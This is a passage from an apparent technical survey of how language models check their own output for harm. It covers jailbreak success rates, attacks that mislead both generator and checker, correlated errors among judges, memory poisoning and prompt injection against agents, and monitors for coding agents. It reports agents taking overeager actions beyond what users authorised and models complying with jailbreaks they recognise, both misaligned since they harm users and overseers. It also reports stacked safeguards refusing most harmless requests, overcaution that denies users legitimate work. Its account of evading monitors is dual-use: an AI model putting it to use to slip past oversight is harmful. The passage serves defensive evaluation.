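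Studies conflict on whether more reasoning reduces a model's bias toward its own text. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models were more inclined to prefer their own answers when those answers were wrong, and that longer reasoning before the verdict reduced this tendency. But when Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating its own risky code, more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. This may be because the first study used questions with a correct answer that reasoning could find, whereas harm ratings have no such answer to check against.

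### From verdict to refusal

A correct verdict protects the user only if something acts on it. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how models can recognise a jailbreak and still comply with it. MPT 30B did the same under intention analysis. If ordinary software, rather than the model, acts on the verdict, the remaining errors are the model's misjudgments, which the developer can measure.

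### What a developer needs to measure

Published error rates rarely transfer to a new product, because they depend on the prompt, the model and the text. A developer needs to measure the actual checker's true and false positive rates on the generator's own answers, in the product's conversation format. People should label both flagged and released answers, because labelling only the flagged ones, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, gives the precision but not the number of misses. Harmful answers are rare in ordinary traffic, so most of the harmful examples will have to come from deliberate attacks on the system.

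An overall rate can also hide large differences:

- **Language.** *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) cites a study of fact-checking in which language models had limited accuracy and often gave no verdict, especially outside widely used languages and familiar topics. That study did not concern harm, but SelfDefend's tuned checkers also did badly in Bengali. The developer should count missing verdicts separately.
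- **Topic.** When *A Coin Flip for Safety* kept only the 41 requests whose answers were easiest to judge, out of 100, average accuracy rose to 70%. Choosing the requests from the same results exaggerates the gain, but accuracy clearly varied between subjects.
- **Answer length.** A long answer can bury one harmful paragraph in harmless text, and JailMeter's results suggest that padding misleads judges. A very short answer may make no sense without the request.

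These measurements require many labelled answers. If a checker catches 90 of 100 harmful answers in one language, the 95% confidence interval for its true positive rate runs from about 83% to 94%. If it flags 10 of 1,000 harmless answers, the interval for its false positive rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Testing all 120 combinations of five languages, eight topics and three lengths would take 12,000 harmful answers at 100 per combination. It is more practical to measure results by language, by topic and by length separately, then collect more answers for the combinations that look weak.

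## When the attack reaches the checker

The error rates in the last section come from texts that weren't written to mislead the checker. An attacker who knows about the checker can try to mislead both copies of the model. If the checker reads the request, it reads the attacker's own words. If it reads only the answer, the attacker can try to make the generator include text that influences the verdict. Even when the attacker doesn't target the checker, both copies may miss the same kinds of harm because they have the same weights.

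Something as simple as an apology can influence a verdict. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 models which of two answers was safer. The answers were identical except that one opened with an apology, so the correct verdict was a tie. Nine of the models favoured the apologetic version, and GPT-4 Turbo did so almost every time. The effect was much weaker when the two answers came from different models and differed in content, with the apology moving a model's win rate by at most 15 percentage points. These judges were comparing answers, so the experiment doesn't show how often an apology would get a harmful answer past a yes-or-no check.

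### Attacking both copies at once

Brown and colleagues tested self-checks by attacking first only the generator, then both the generator and the checker. They sent 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, each with an adversarial suffix, to three generators: Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna and GPT-4 each served as the checker, which read the request, the answer or both, and replied "safe" or "unsafe". The table gives attack success rates when the suffix targeted only the generator.

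| What the checker reads | Llama 2 checks Llama 2 | Vicuna checks Vicuna | GPT-4 checks Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 45% | 95% | 95% |
| Request | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Answer | 1% | 0% | 7% |
| Request and answer | 2% | 3% | 7% |

Checking the request worked best here. The suffix jailbroke Vicuna on 95 of the 100 requests when Vicuna was the generator, but never misled it when it was the checker. Brown and colleagues conclude that such a suffix makes a model write harmful text without damaging its ability to recognise harmful text. If so, two copies of a model won't necessarily fail on the same text just because they have the same weights.

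The zeros probably overstate how well the checkers recognised harm. When the researchers added an attack suffix to harmless requests, such as how to plan a camping trip, the three open checkers flagged every one and GPT-4 flagged 68%. Without the suffix, no checker flagged more than 2% of the same requests. The checkers were therefore reacting at least partly to the strange string of characters, which a jailbreak in fluent prose would not contain.

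The researchers then prepared texts meant to mislead generator and checker together. Four versions of the attack put the misleading text in the request. Another, which they call the copy-paste attack, makes the generator repeat misleading text in its answer. Each cell below gives the attack success rate against the generator alone, then with the self-check. (The paper appears to use the same model for both copies here, though one passage names only Vicuna as the generator.)

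| Attack | Checker reads | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request, version 1 | request | 16% → 14% | 61% → 59% |
| Request, version 1 | both | 11% → 2% | 57% → 49% |
| Request, version 2 | request | 10% → 4% | 40% → 18% |
| Request, version 2 | both | 16% → 6% | 30% → 2% |
| Request, version 3 | request | 27% → 27% | 81% → 57% |
| Request, version 3 | both | 28% → 15% | 43% → 21% |
| Request, version 4 | both | 63% → 37% | 16% → 6% |
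| Copy-paste | answer | 23% → 21% | 67% → 67% |
| Copy-paste | both | 48% → 6% | 80% → 21% |

An attack that has to mislead both the generator and the checker usually works less well on the generator. The attack success rate for Vicuna without a checker fell from 95% to between 16% and 81%. Brown and colleagues emphasise that a system with a self-check still did better under attack than an undefended generator, but in some results the checker did not contribute to this improvement. When Vicuna read only its answers, it missed every harmful one, so the whole drop from 95% to 67% came from the attack's weaker effect on the generator.

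Dividing the second figure in a cell by the first gives the share of the generator's harmful answers that the checker missed. In all eight comparisons that the table allows between settings for the same attack and model, this share was smaller when the checker read both texts. For Vicuna under the copy-paste attack, it fell from 100% to 26%.

Brown and colleagues do not explain this ranking. They had suggested that a checker that isn't shown the user's text might be harder to attack, but the result for Vicuna contradicts this. Perhaps seeing a harmful request next to a harmful answer gives the checker more evidence of harm, which the misleading text then has to outweigh. Or the text for the copy-paste attack, which the researchers prepared once per checker, may have suited one prompt format better than the other.

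Even in the best setting, version 4 on Llama 2, between 20% and 44% of attacks got past both copies in further runs. The higher figure is close to the 45% that succeeded with no defence. The paper describes its attacks as baselines and says that stronger ones may exist, much as RAIN's developers left adaptive attacks to others. The paper also tested only English requests and attacks based on adversarial suffixes.

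### Defining harm and enforcing the definition

The drop in Vicuna's protection shows why Kim and colleagues, in their work on the "purple" models, treat a success rate against one attack as an upper bound. A defence's strength is its success rate against the worst attack:

strength = minimum, over all attacks A, of the defence's success rate against A

Nobody can test every attack, and testing more attacks can only leave the worst result unchanged or make it worse. A measured attack success rate of 0% is therefore only a lower bound on the worst-case rate.

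The true value can be far below the bound. Kim and colleagues trained their purple models further on questions with adversarial suffixes, and the models then avoided the word every time on new suffixes of the same kind. But when the researchers prepared suffixes against the retrained models, two of the models avoided the word less than 9% of the time and Vicuna never did. Three defences that work on the input also weakened. Rewording the question, showing the model example refusals and filtering out improbable text each protected Vicuna completely against the original suffixes, but only 37.5%, 6.7% and 6.7% of the time, respectively, once the attack took the defence into account. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports that evaluations in 2025 found many published defences weaken in this way under adaptive attack.

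An output filter avoids the problem in the purple case. If a filter discards every answer that fits its definition of unsafe, an attack can succeed only with an unsafe answer that the definition misses. For the purple models, the definition covers exactly the unsafe answers, so no such answer exists. A filter's definition of harm doesn't match the truly harmful answers exactly, so an attacker can look for harmful answers that it misses.

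Kim and colleagues conclude that researchers should consider output filters as a baseline defence and work much harder on definitions. To show that a good benchmark result may mean little, they filtered the answers of five models with Perspective, a Google service that scores text for toxicity. On a benchmark that also uses Perspective as its judge, toxic outputs fell from between 32% and 92% to zero, which was inevitable because the filter and the judge used the same definition. When Brown and colleagues used Perspective to check Vicuna's answers to attacked requests, 60% of the attacks still succeeded. Perspective detects abusive language, so it can miss politely worded instructions for a crime.

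A definition can also cover too much. The HarmBench classifier caught 97% of harmful answers in Gao's test, but as a filter in Kim and colleagues' experiment, it rejected 64.3% of a model's answers to reading-comprehension questions. The researchers suggest combining filtering with training or input checks, so that the filter has fewer answers to reject and causes less delay.

In a self-check, D̂ is the set of outputs that the checker labels harmful. Misleading text can therefore move an answer outside D̂ without making it any less harmful.

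### Hiding the request

The simplest remedy is to show the checker only the answer, which keeps the attacker's text out of its prompt and gives it less to read. The copy-paste attack gets around this by telling the generator to copy the attacker's text into its answer, so it depends on how well the generator follows instructions. When the checker read only the answer, Vicuna carried out the copying instruction 82% of the time and Llama 2 29% of the time. This remedy could therefore become weaker as models get better at following instructions.

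Hiding the request also makes it harder to interpret a disguised answer, which was a weakness of Anthropic's first classifier system. Disguises can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks that split up the request and obscured the answer. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and 49% under the other. The gap between the two results suggests that an attacker could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

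A developer could run one check on the answer alone and another on the request and answer together, and block the answer if either check flags it. Misleading text in the request would not reach the first checker, and the second could use the request to interpret a coded answer. This takes another model call for every answer and adds the second check's false alarms to those of the first. An attack that puts misleading text in both the request and the answer might still get past both checks.

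### Using a different model

If the checker is a different model, text prepared to mislead the generator's own weights may not work on it. The attacks on Vicuna give some evidence of this. Brown and colleagues also ran three versions of the request attack with GPT-4 as the checker and Vicuna as the generator:

| Attack, with the checker reading both texts | No checker | Vicuna checks | GPT-4 checks |
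|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 57% | 49% | 1% |
| Version 2 | 30% | 2% | 1% |
| Version 3 | 43% | 21% | 10% |

GPT-4 was a much more capable model, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of different weights from the benefit of a better judge. The attack texts were also apparently the ones prepared for Vicuna, so for GPT-4 they were close to static attacks. OpenAI's moderation service stopped nothing on the same three versions, so a different checker can easily be worse.

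Using a second model as the checker means the developer must run it or pay for it. If another company operates it, the developer must also send users' conversations there. The remaining weakness is that different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike between accurate models, and between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, and that question difficulty explained little of that trend.

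Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. The models averaged 92% accuracy on a general test set, but their errors correlated at 0.56, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means two models err on exactly the same items. On safety comparisons, accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60. Choosing a model from another company made little difference. On the general set, errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different companies and at 0.40 among three versions of Google's Gemini.

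Pairs of a leading model and a small open one had a correlation of only 0.07. A small checker might therefore catch some things that a large generator would miss when checking its own output, though it would also make many more mistakes, since the small models averaged 66% accuracy on the general set. All of these correlations are between two judges that faced no attack, so they don't measure how often a checker misses the answers that an attack gets a generator to write.

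Self-preference is a weaker reason to change models, since tests of safety judgments found little of it.

### Combining checkers

Software can also use several checkers and block an answer if any of them flags it. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same answers. Suppose that an attack has produced 1,000 harmful answers and that each of two checkers misses 100 of them (invented numbers). If p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, the share of harmful answers that both miss is

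p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Alotaibi and Ahmed use this identity for two safeguards that read the same input. With both miss rates at 10%, it gives:

| Correlation between misses | Harmful answers released with one checker | With two checkers | Stopped by adding the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 28 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 55 | 45 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 82 | 18 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

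A developer who multiplied the two rates would expect 10 breaches, but at a correlation of 0.5 there would be 55. The second checker is still useful, though it removes half as many breaches as expected.

A shared blind spot can easily produce a correlation of this size. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 answers use a disguise that neither checker detects, and each checker independently misses 50 of the other 950. Both miss the 50 disguised answers and about 3 others, which gives a correlation of 0.47. An attacker who discovers the disguise will use it every time, and the second checker will stop none of the attacks. A correlation measured on a fixed set of attacks can therefore be too optimistic, as can a miss rate.

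Adding more checkers brings less and less. If k checkers have an average error correlation of ρ, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent checkers that would provide the same amount of information about the average error rate:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the effective number of judges was 2.2, and adding more similar judges could not raise it above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

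Hossain and colleagues point out that the formula measures information and does not predict how accurate a vote will be. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 on their general test set, but the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On the safety comparisons, the mixed group did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that a carefully chosen panel of models was also less sensitive to superficial wording, such as added apologies, though even the best panel was still affected.

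Two safeguards may fail on the same harmful requests because those requests are easier to get answered, not because the safeguards share a flaw. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this with seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, including a trained guard model and two probes but no self-check. They attacked each safeguard separately and compared which of 100 harmful requests succeeded. Excluding the guard model, the correlations between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. But two runs of the same attack on Vicuna with no safeguard had an average correlation of 0.62. Accounting for how easily each request succeeded without a safeguard removed 71% of the correlation between the safeguards. On Llama 2, which resists attacks better, it removed only 34%.

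They also tested combinations of safeguards against an attack that took the safeguards into account. None of the four pairs they tried did better than its stronger member alone. With all seven safeguards, the attack succeeded 2.3% of the time, compared with 3.0% for the guard model alone and 74% for undefended Vicuna. But the full combination refused 83% of harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones, compared with 26% for the guard model alone and 8% for undefended Vicuna. On a separate set of harmless requests, the combination refused 398 out of 400.

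Some of these refusals came from interactions between the safeguards. Of the 100 harmless requests on related topics, the full combination refused 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own. Two of the safeguards change the generator's input, so the others no longer receive the input on which the researchers tested them individually. Checkers that only read a text and return a verdict wouldn't interact this way, but their false alarms would still add up unless they occurred on the same texts.

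### Adding a trained classifier

Training can give a checker a more precise definition of harm than the word "harmful" in a prompt. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the 8-billion-parameter guard model was the only safeguard that stopped most attacks. It checked both requests and answers and blocked at least 96% of the prompts in each of three types of attack. A different attack, in which a language model rewrites its own prompts, succeeded 19% of the time against the guard model with a thirtieth of the computing budget. The 3.0% was therefore another upper bound on the guard model's strength, not a measurement of it.

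The developer needs labelled examples to train a classifier, has to run it on every conversation, and must retrain it if the definition of harm changes. The classifier also raises its own false alarms, often on questions about the subjects it monitors. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic tested its classifiers on ordinary users' questions about chemistry. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 3.6% of them without the classifiers, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%.

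Attackers can also target a trained classifier, and in one test Llama-Guard2 was no harder to mislead than Vicuna, an ordinary chat model. Brown and colleagues used the copy-paste attack on Vicuna and found that 28% of attacks succeeded when Llama-Guard2 checked both texts, compared with 21% when Vicuna checked itself. Vicuna had produced harmful answers less often in the Llama-Guard2 test, so the checkers' miss rates differed more than the success rates did. Llama-Guard2 missed 64% of the harmful answers it read, while Vicuna missed 26%.

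A trained classifier can still complement a self-check if the two miss different answers. Cunningham and colleagues found that pairing a probe with a classifier worked better than pairing two classifiers, whose scores were more alike. A developer has to attack the finished combination to find out how well it works. In all five of Alotaibi and Ahmed's Vicuna combinations without the guard model, attacks succeeded more often than expected from the results for the individual safeguards. The largest combination had six safeguards, with an expected attack success rate of 47% and a measured rate of 57%.

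## A 2026 comparison inside an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. It makes a plan, calls tools such as a web search or an email program, reads what they return and decides what to do next. Many agents also have a memory, which is text the software saves in one session and adds to the model's prompt in later ones. Suppose a user tells an agent to pay a supplier's latest invoice. The agent finds the invoice in the inbox, takes the supplier's bank details from memory, makes the payment and replies "I have paid the invoice." If the bank details in memory were false, the agent has already sent the money to the wrong account when it writes its reply, and the reply looks harmless.

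In September 2026, Mia and colleagues published a comparison of 16 defences in a single agent framework with tools, retrieval and memory. Either Qwen3.5-4B or Llama 3.1 8B wrote the final answers, but by default Qwen chose the tools in both cases. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, judged the results.

### Jailbreaks in the user's request

The researchers applied nine attacks to 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, with Llama writing the answers. They also gave both models the plain requests in XSTest, 200 harmful and 250 safe. The table shows the results for the defences covered in earlier sections. Self-evaluation appears to be the yes-or-no check on the finished answer.

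| Defence | Jailbreaks that succeeded, Llama | Plain harmful requests answered, Llama / Qwen | Safe requests refused, Llama / Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.00% | 2.51% / 3.67% | 8.0% / 2.4% |
| Self-evaluation | 17.78% | 3.52% / 1.56% | 5.2% / 4.4% |
| Self-reminder | 6.44% | 2.01% / 1.01% | 22.0% / 4.8% |
| PARDEN | 5.33% | 2.50% / 44.33% | 17.6% / 50.0% |
| SafeProbing | 5.11% | 2.00% / 1.00% | 6.4% / 7.6% |
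| Intention analysis | 4.22% | 0.50% / 2.59% | 32.4% / 23.2% |

153 of the 450 jailbreak attempts succeeded without a defence, and 80 succeeded with self-evaluation. If the runs are comparable, the check stopped about half of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. That is far below the 98% that Phute and colleagues reported in 2023.

The effect varied widely between attacks. With self-evaluation, the success rate of CodeChameleon fell from 62% to 22% and that of AutoDAN from 76% to 44%, but that of TAP, an automated attack similar to PAIR, only fell from 40% to 38%. The success rate of a cipher-based attack fell from 40% to zero, which accounts for 20 of the 73 attacks stopped. However, 14 of the 16 defences reduced that rate to zero, so this result is little evidence that self-evaluation is especially effective. GCG failed on all 50 requests when the agent had no defence, although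 it had usually succeeded against the same model in Phan and colleagues' tests. GCG's suffixes may have come from a different model, or the agent's own instructions may have disrupted them.

The self-reminder stopped many more jailbreaks than self-evaluation, but with it Llama refused 22.0% of the safe requests, compared with 5.2% with self-evaluation and 8.0% with no defence. Self-evaluation can only block answers, so it can't make a model refuse less. The difference between 5.2% and 8.0% is only seven requests out of 250 and is probably random variation between runs. The self-reminder led to 35 more refusals than no defence, which is too many to explain this way.

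SafeProbing had the best balance on Llama, with few successful jailbreaks and few refusals of safe requests. Mia and colleagues list it among the defences that modify the model, so they probably used the version with a tuned checker, which isn't a self-check. On Qwen it nearly doubled the response time, from 72 to 141 seconds. Intention analysis let through the fewest jailbreaks of the methods in the table, but with it Llama refused almost a third of the safe requests. Prompt Guard and Robust Aligned let through none of the plain harmful requests, but only because they refused all the safe ones too.

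The results also depend heavily on the model. With PARDEN, which has the model repeat its answer, 2.50% of the plain harmful requests succeeded on Llama and 44.33% on Qwen, although Qwen answered only 3.67% with no defence. As originally designed, PARDEN releases either the original answer or a refusal, so it can't cause an increase like this. On Llama, a combined score for the quality of answers to safe requests also fell from 76.00% to 38.75%, more than the refusals seem to explain. The framework may have given the user something other than the original answer, such as the shortened repeat. These figures are therefore weak evidence about repetition as a test for harm, but they show how badly a published defence can work after a developer moves it to a new model and framework.

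Mia and colleagues combined security, usefulness and efficiency into one score for each defence. Self-evaluation ranked first on Llama with 97.1 out of 100, just ahead of using no defence, at 96.5. The self-reminder ranked first on Qwen. The security part of the score uses the plain requests from XSTest, nearly all of which the models handled safely without a defence. It excludes the nine jailbreaks, so the ranking is a poor guide for developers worried about jailbreaks.

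### Harmless answers after unsafe steps

For the agent test, the researchers used AgentHarm, a public set of harmful multi-step tasks, with Llama as the answering model. MINJA attacks the agent's memory, TRACE attacks its planning, and AgenticRed automatically develops jailbreak prompts. The fourth column shows the share of unsafe memory entries for MINJA and the share of unsafe plans for TRACE and AgenticRed.

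| Attack | Defence | Harmful final answers | Unsafe memory or plans | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 13.46% | 26.00% | 31.97 s |
| MINJA | none | 17.31% | 93.18% | 32.71 s |
| MINJA | self-reminder | 5.77% | 93.62% | 30.59 s |
| MINJA | self-evaluation | 0% | 95.65% | 103.59 s |
| TRACE | none | 11.54% | 91.49% | 122.11 s |
| TRACE | self-reminder | 11.54% | 89.36% | 121.80 s |
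| TRACE | self-evaluation | 0% | 93.62% | 502.96 s |
| AgenticRed | none | 25.00% | 35.14% | 338.41 s |
| AgenticRed | self-reminder | 19.23% | 35.90% | 347.97 s |
| AgenticRed | self-evaluation | 0% | 26.09% | 573.02 s |

With self-evaluation, none of the final answers were harmful. The percentages in the third column imply 52 cases per row, so the three attacks produced 28 harmful answers without a defence. A checker that missed half, as self-evaluation did with the nine jailbreaks, would almost never catch all 28. The harm in these answers may have been easier to see. But zero harmful answers in 52 cases is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

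The steps before the answer remained unsafe. With self-evaluation, 95.65% of memory entries were unsafe under MINJA, and 93.62% of plans were unsafe under TRACE. Both figures are slightly higher than without self-evaluation, but the increases are too small to be meaningful. Under MINJA, the agent retrieved the planted content every time, with or without a defence.

A check on the final answer can't prevent these steps because it runs after them. It can't recall an email or restore a deleted file, and it may not detect the problem if the answer doesn't mention it. In the invoice example, a check that blocked the final reply would leave the money in the wrong account and the user unaware that the agent had paid. The false bank details would also remain in memory, where the agent could use them for the next invoice.

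However, the rates of unsafe steps don't measure damage. Even with no attack, the judge rated 75% of the task-related tool interactions unsafe, presumably because the tasks are harmful. TRACE raised the share of unsafe plans from 26% to 91%, yet the number of harmful final answers fell from seven to six. The tools also had no effects outside the experiment. If Qwen chose the tools here, as it did by default, the tool calls weren't Llama's, so Llama's check on its own answer was not a self-check on those calls.

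Self-evaluation also slowed the agent under attack, adding 71 seconds per case under MINJA and 381 under TRACE. It added less than one second on ordinary prompts, as Llama's average response time rose from 13.64 to 14.40 seconds and Qwen's from 72.44 to 73.33. A developer therefore can't safely estimate the delay from ordinary traffic alone. Mia and colleagues do not explain why the delay was longer under attack. TRACE uses feedback to improve its attempts, so a blocked answer might lead to more attempts, but that wouldn't explain the delay under MINJA, where the number of tool calls also hardly changed.

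The study tested only two small models, and larger ones may judge their own answers better. For the nine jailbreaks, the researchers checked the verdicts both by hand and with GPT-5-mini, but for the agent tests they name only GPT-5-mini as the judge. If GPT-5-mini missed the same harmful answers as the self-check, the true figures would be higher than the zeros in the table.

### Checking an action before it happens

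The obvious remedy is to run the check before each tool call. *ToolSafe* (2026) defines such a check as a function:

y = f(a, H, u, T)

Here a is the proposed action, H is the history of earlier actions and their results, u is the user's request, T is the description of the available tools, and y is the verdict on whether the action is unsafe. An agent that makes 20 tool calls therefore needs up to 20 verdicts, and one wrong verdict can make a harmless request fail.

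The question from LLM Self Defense needs little change for this purpose. *LCO* (2026) instead asks the model whether the next action is safe to execute, and tells it to work out what safety means for the task. For example, irreversible changes matter most when the agent operates a computer, and physical hazards when it controls a robot.

The developer must also decide what information the checker receives and what happens if it fails. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026), the checker receives the request, up to 20 earlier steps and the full details of the proposed call, but not the agent's reasoning. If the checker crashes, takes too long or returns an unreadable reply, the software blocks the action. This rule resolves the unclear verdicts found in the 2023 experiment, but it also causes more false alarms.

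Three studies from 2026 measured guards on agents that use tools. In *CT0*, the agent and two of the guards appear to be the same cybersecurity model, with one guard in a fast mode and the other in a slower one, so this study is the closest of the three to a self-check. The attacks were prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that the agent reads. *Think Twice Before You Act* tested Tool-Guard, which uses a model to validate actions and defends against false descriptions of tools. *LEANGUARD* replaces the model's judgment with rules that a program can verify formally.

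| Guard | Attacks that succeeded: without → with guard | Harmless tasks completed: without → with guard |
|---|---|---|
| CT0, fast mode | 16 → 4 of 64 | 23 → 13 of 32 |
| CT0, slower mode | 16 → 2 of 64 | 23 → 22 of 32 |
| Tool-Guard with GPT-4o, travel tasks | 85% → 0% | 65% → 65% |
| LEANGUARD, direct attacks | 59.9% → 2.5% | 60.2% → 24.3% |

All four guards stopped most attacks, but two also prevented much of the agent's useful work. The two CT0 guards differed mainly in false alarms, and the slower mode made the agent fail only one harmless task. This is encouraging for self-checks, but the test had just 32 tasks and two fixed attacks. Tool-Guard's result also comes from a small test, probably of 20 tasks, run by the defence's developers.

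LEANGUARD can miss harmful text, which is the opposite weakness to a check on the final answer. Attacks that needed no tool call still succeeded 30.2% of the time, compared with 41.0% without the guard. In all 289 attacks that still succeeded in the main test, the guard had allowed either no tool call or only calls that read information. A developer who wants to prevent both harmful text and harmful actions therefore needs a check on each.

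### Checks in coding agents

Two companies now use a language model to approve the actions of coding agents. These checks are self-checks only when the same model also runs the agent. They deal mostly with prompt injection and "overeager" actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user authorised, rather than with users who attempt jailbreaks. But they provide evidence from real use, which the academic studies lack.

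Anthropic launched auto mode for Claude Code, its coding agent, in March 2026 (Willison, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the original checker was Claude Sonnet 4.6. It skips actions that fixed rules already allow, such as reading a file. It makes a quick yes-or-no decision on the rest, and reasons through the case and decides again only if the first decision is to block.

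| Checker | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick decision, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second step removed nearly all the false alarms but increased the misses. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For instance, a request to "clean up" code doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the code's history.

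The checker reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. This keeps out most planted instructions and prevents the agent from persuading the checker that an action is safe. When Anthropic included the explanations and results, the checker did worse on overeager actions. When the checker was given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. Brown and colleagues studied the same trade-off for answers, where showing the checker the request exposed it to an attack but also helped it interpret the text.

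With a false positive rate of 0.4% and independent errors, an agent that makes 200 harmless tool calls has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm. When auto mode blocks an action, it therefore gives the agent the reason and lets it try something safer instead of ending the session. It involves the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode's check with human approval. The company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than real users. Separately, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the checker and helped Anthropic strengthen it. This reduced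 the checker's miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%.

OpenAI has a similar system for Codex, its coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking and reviews only actions that would leave the agent's sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. It rejected 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections in three categories of serious harm, and approved about 99% of requests in real use. Human and automated testers still found ways to mislead it.

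A later test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs gave a less favourable result. Prompt injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.03% of attempts with neither sandbox nor checker, and in 5.83% with Auto-review. The sandbox and checker together stopped about 70% of the attacks that would have worked, well short of 99.3%. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models with auto mode, but only 0.09% had succeeded without it, so the test could show little benefit from the check. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

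### Checking what the agent remembers

A check on tool calls may come too late if the agent's memory already contains a false entry. In the invoice example, a payment to a known supplier looks routine, and nothing in the call shows that an attacker supplied the account number. *The Price of Safety* (2026) sorts defences against false entries by whether they act before the software stores an entry, when it retrieves one, or just before the entry affects a decision. Retrieval usually ranks entries by their similarity to the current task, regardless of source, so a convincing false entry can rank as high as a real one.

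A language model can review each entry before the software stores it. The gate in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) first checks for suspicious phrases using fixed rules, then uses a model for cases the rules can't settle. Each warning lowers a trust score, and the software saves the entry only if the score stays above a threshold.

But the reviewer has to judge the entry before anyone knows how the agent will use it. *MemPoison* (2026) tests a model under this condition, with no access to the agent's later behaviour. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) argues that many harmful entries can't be distinguished from legitimate ones by their content, because they look like ordinary facts or past experiences. The sentence "The supplier's account number has changed" may be true or false, and even a model that was better at recognising harm couldn't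 tell which from the sentence alone. The software can instead record that the sentence came from an unverified email, and keep the agent from using it for payments until the user confirms it.
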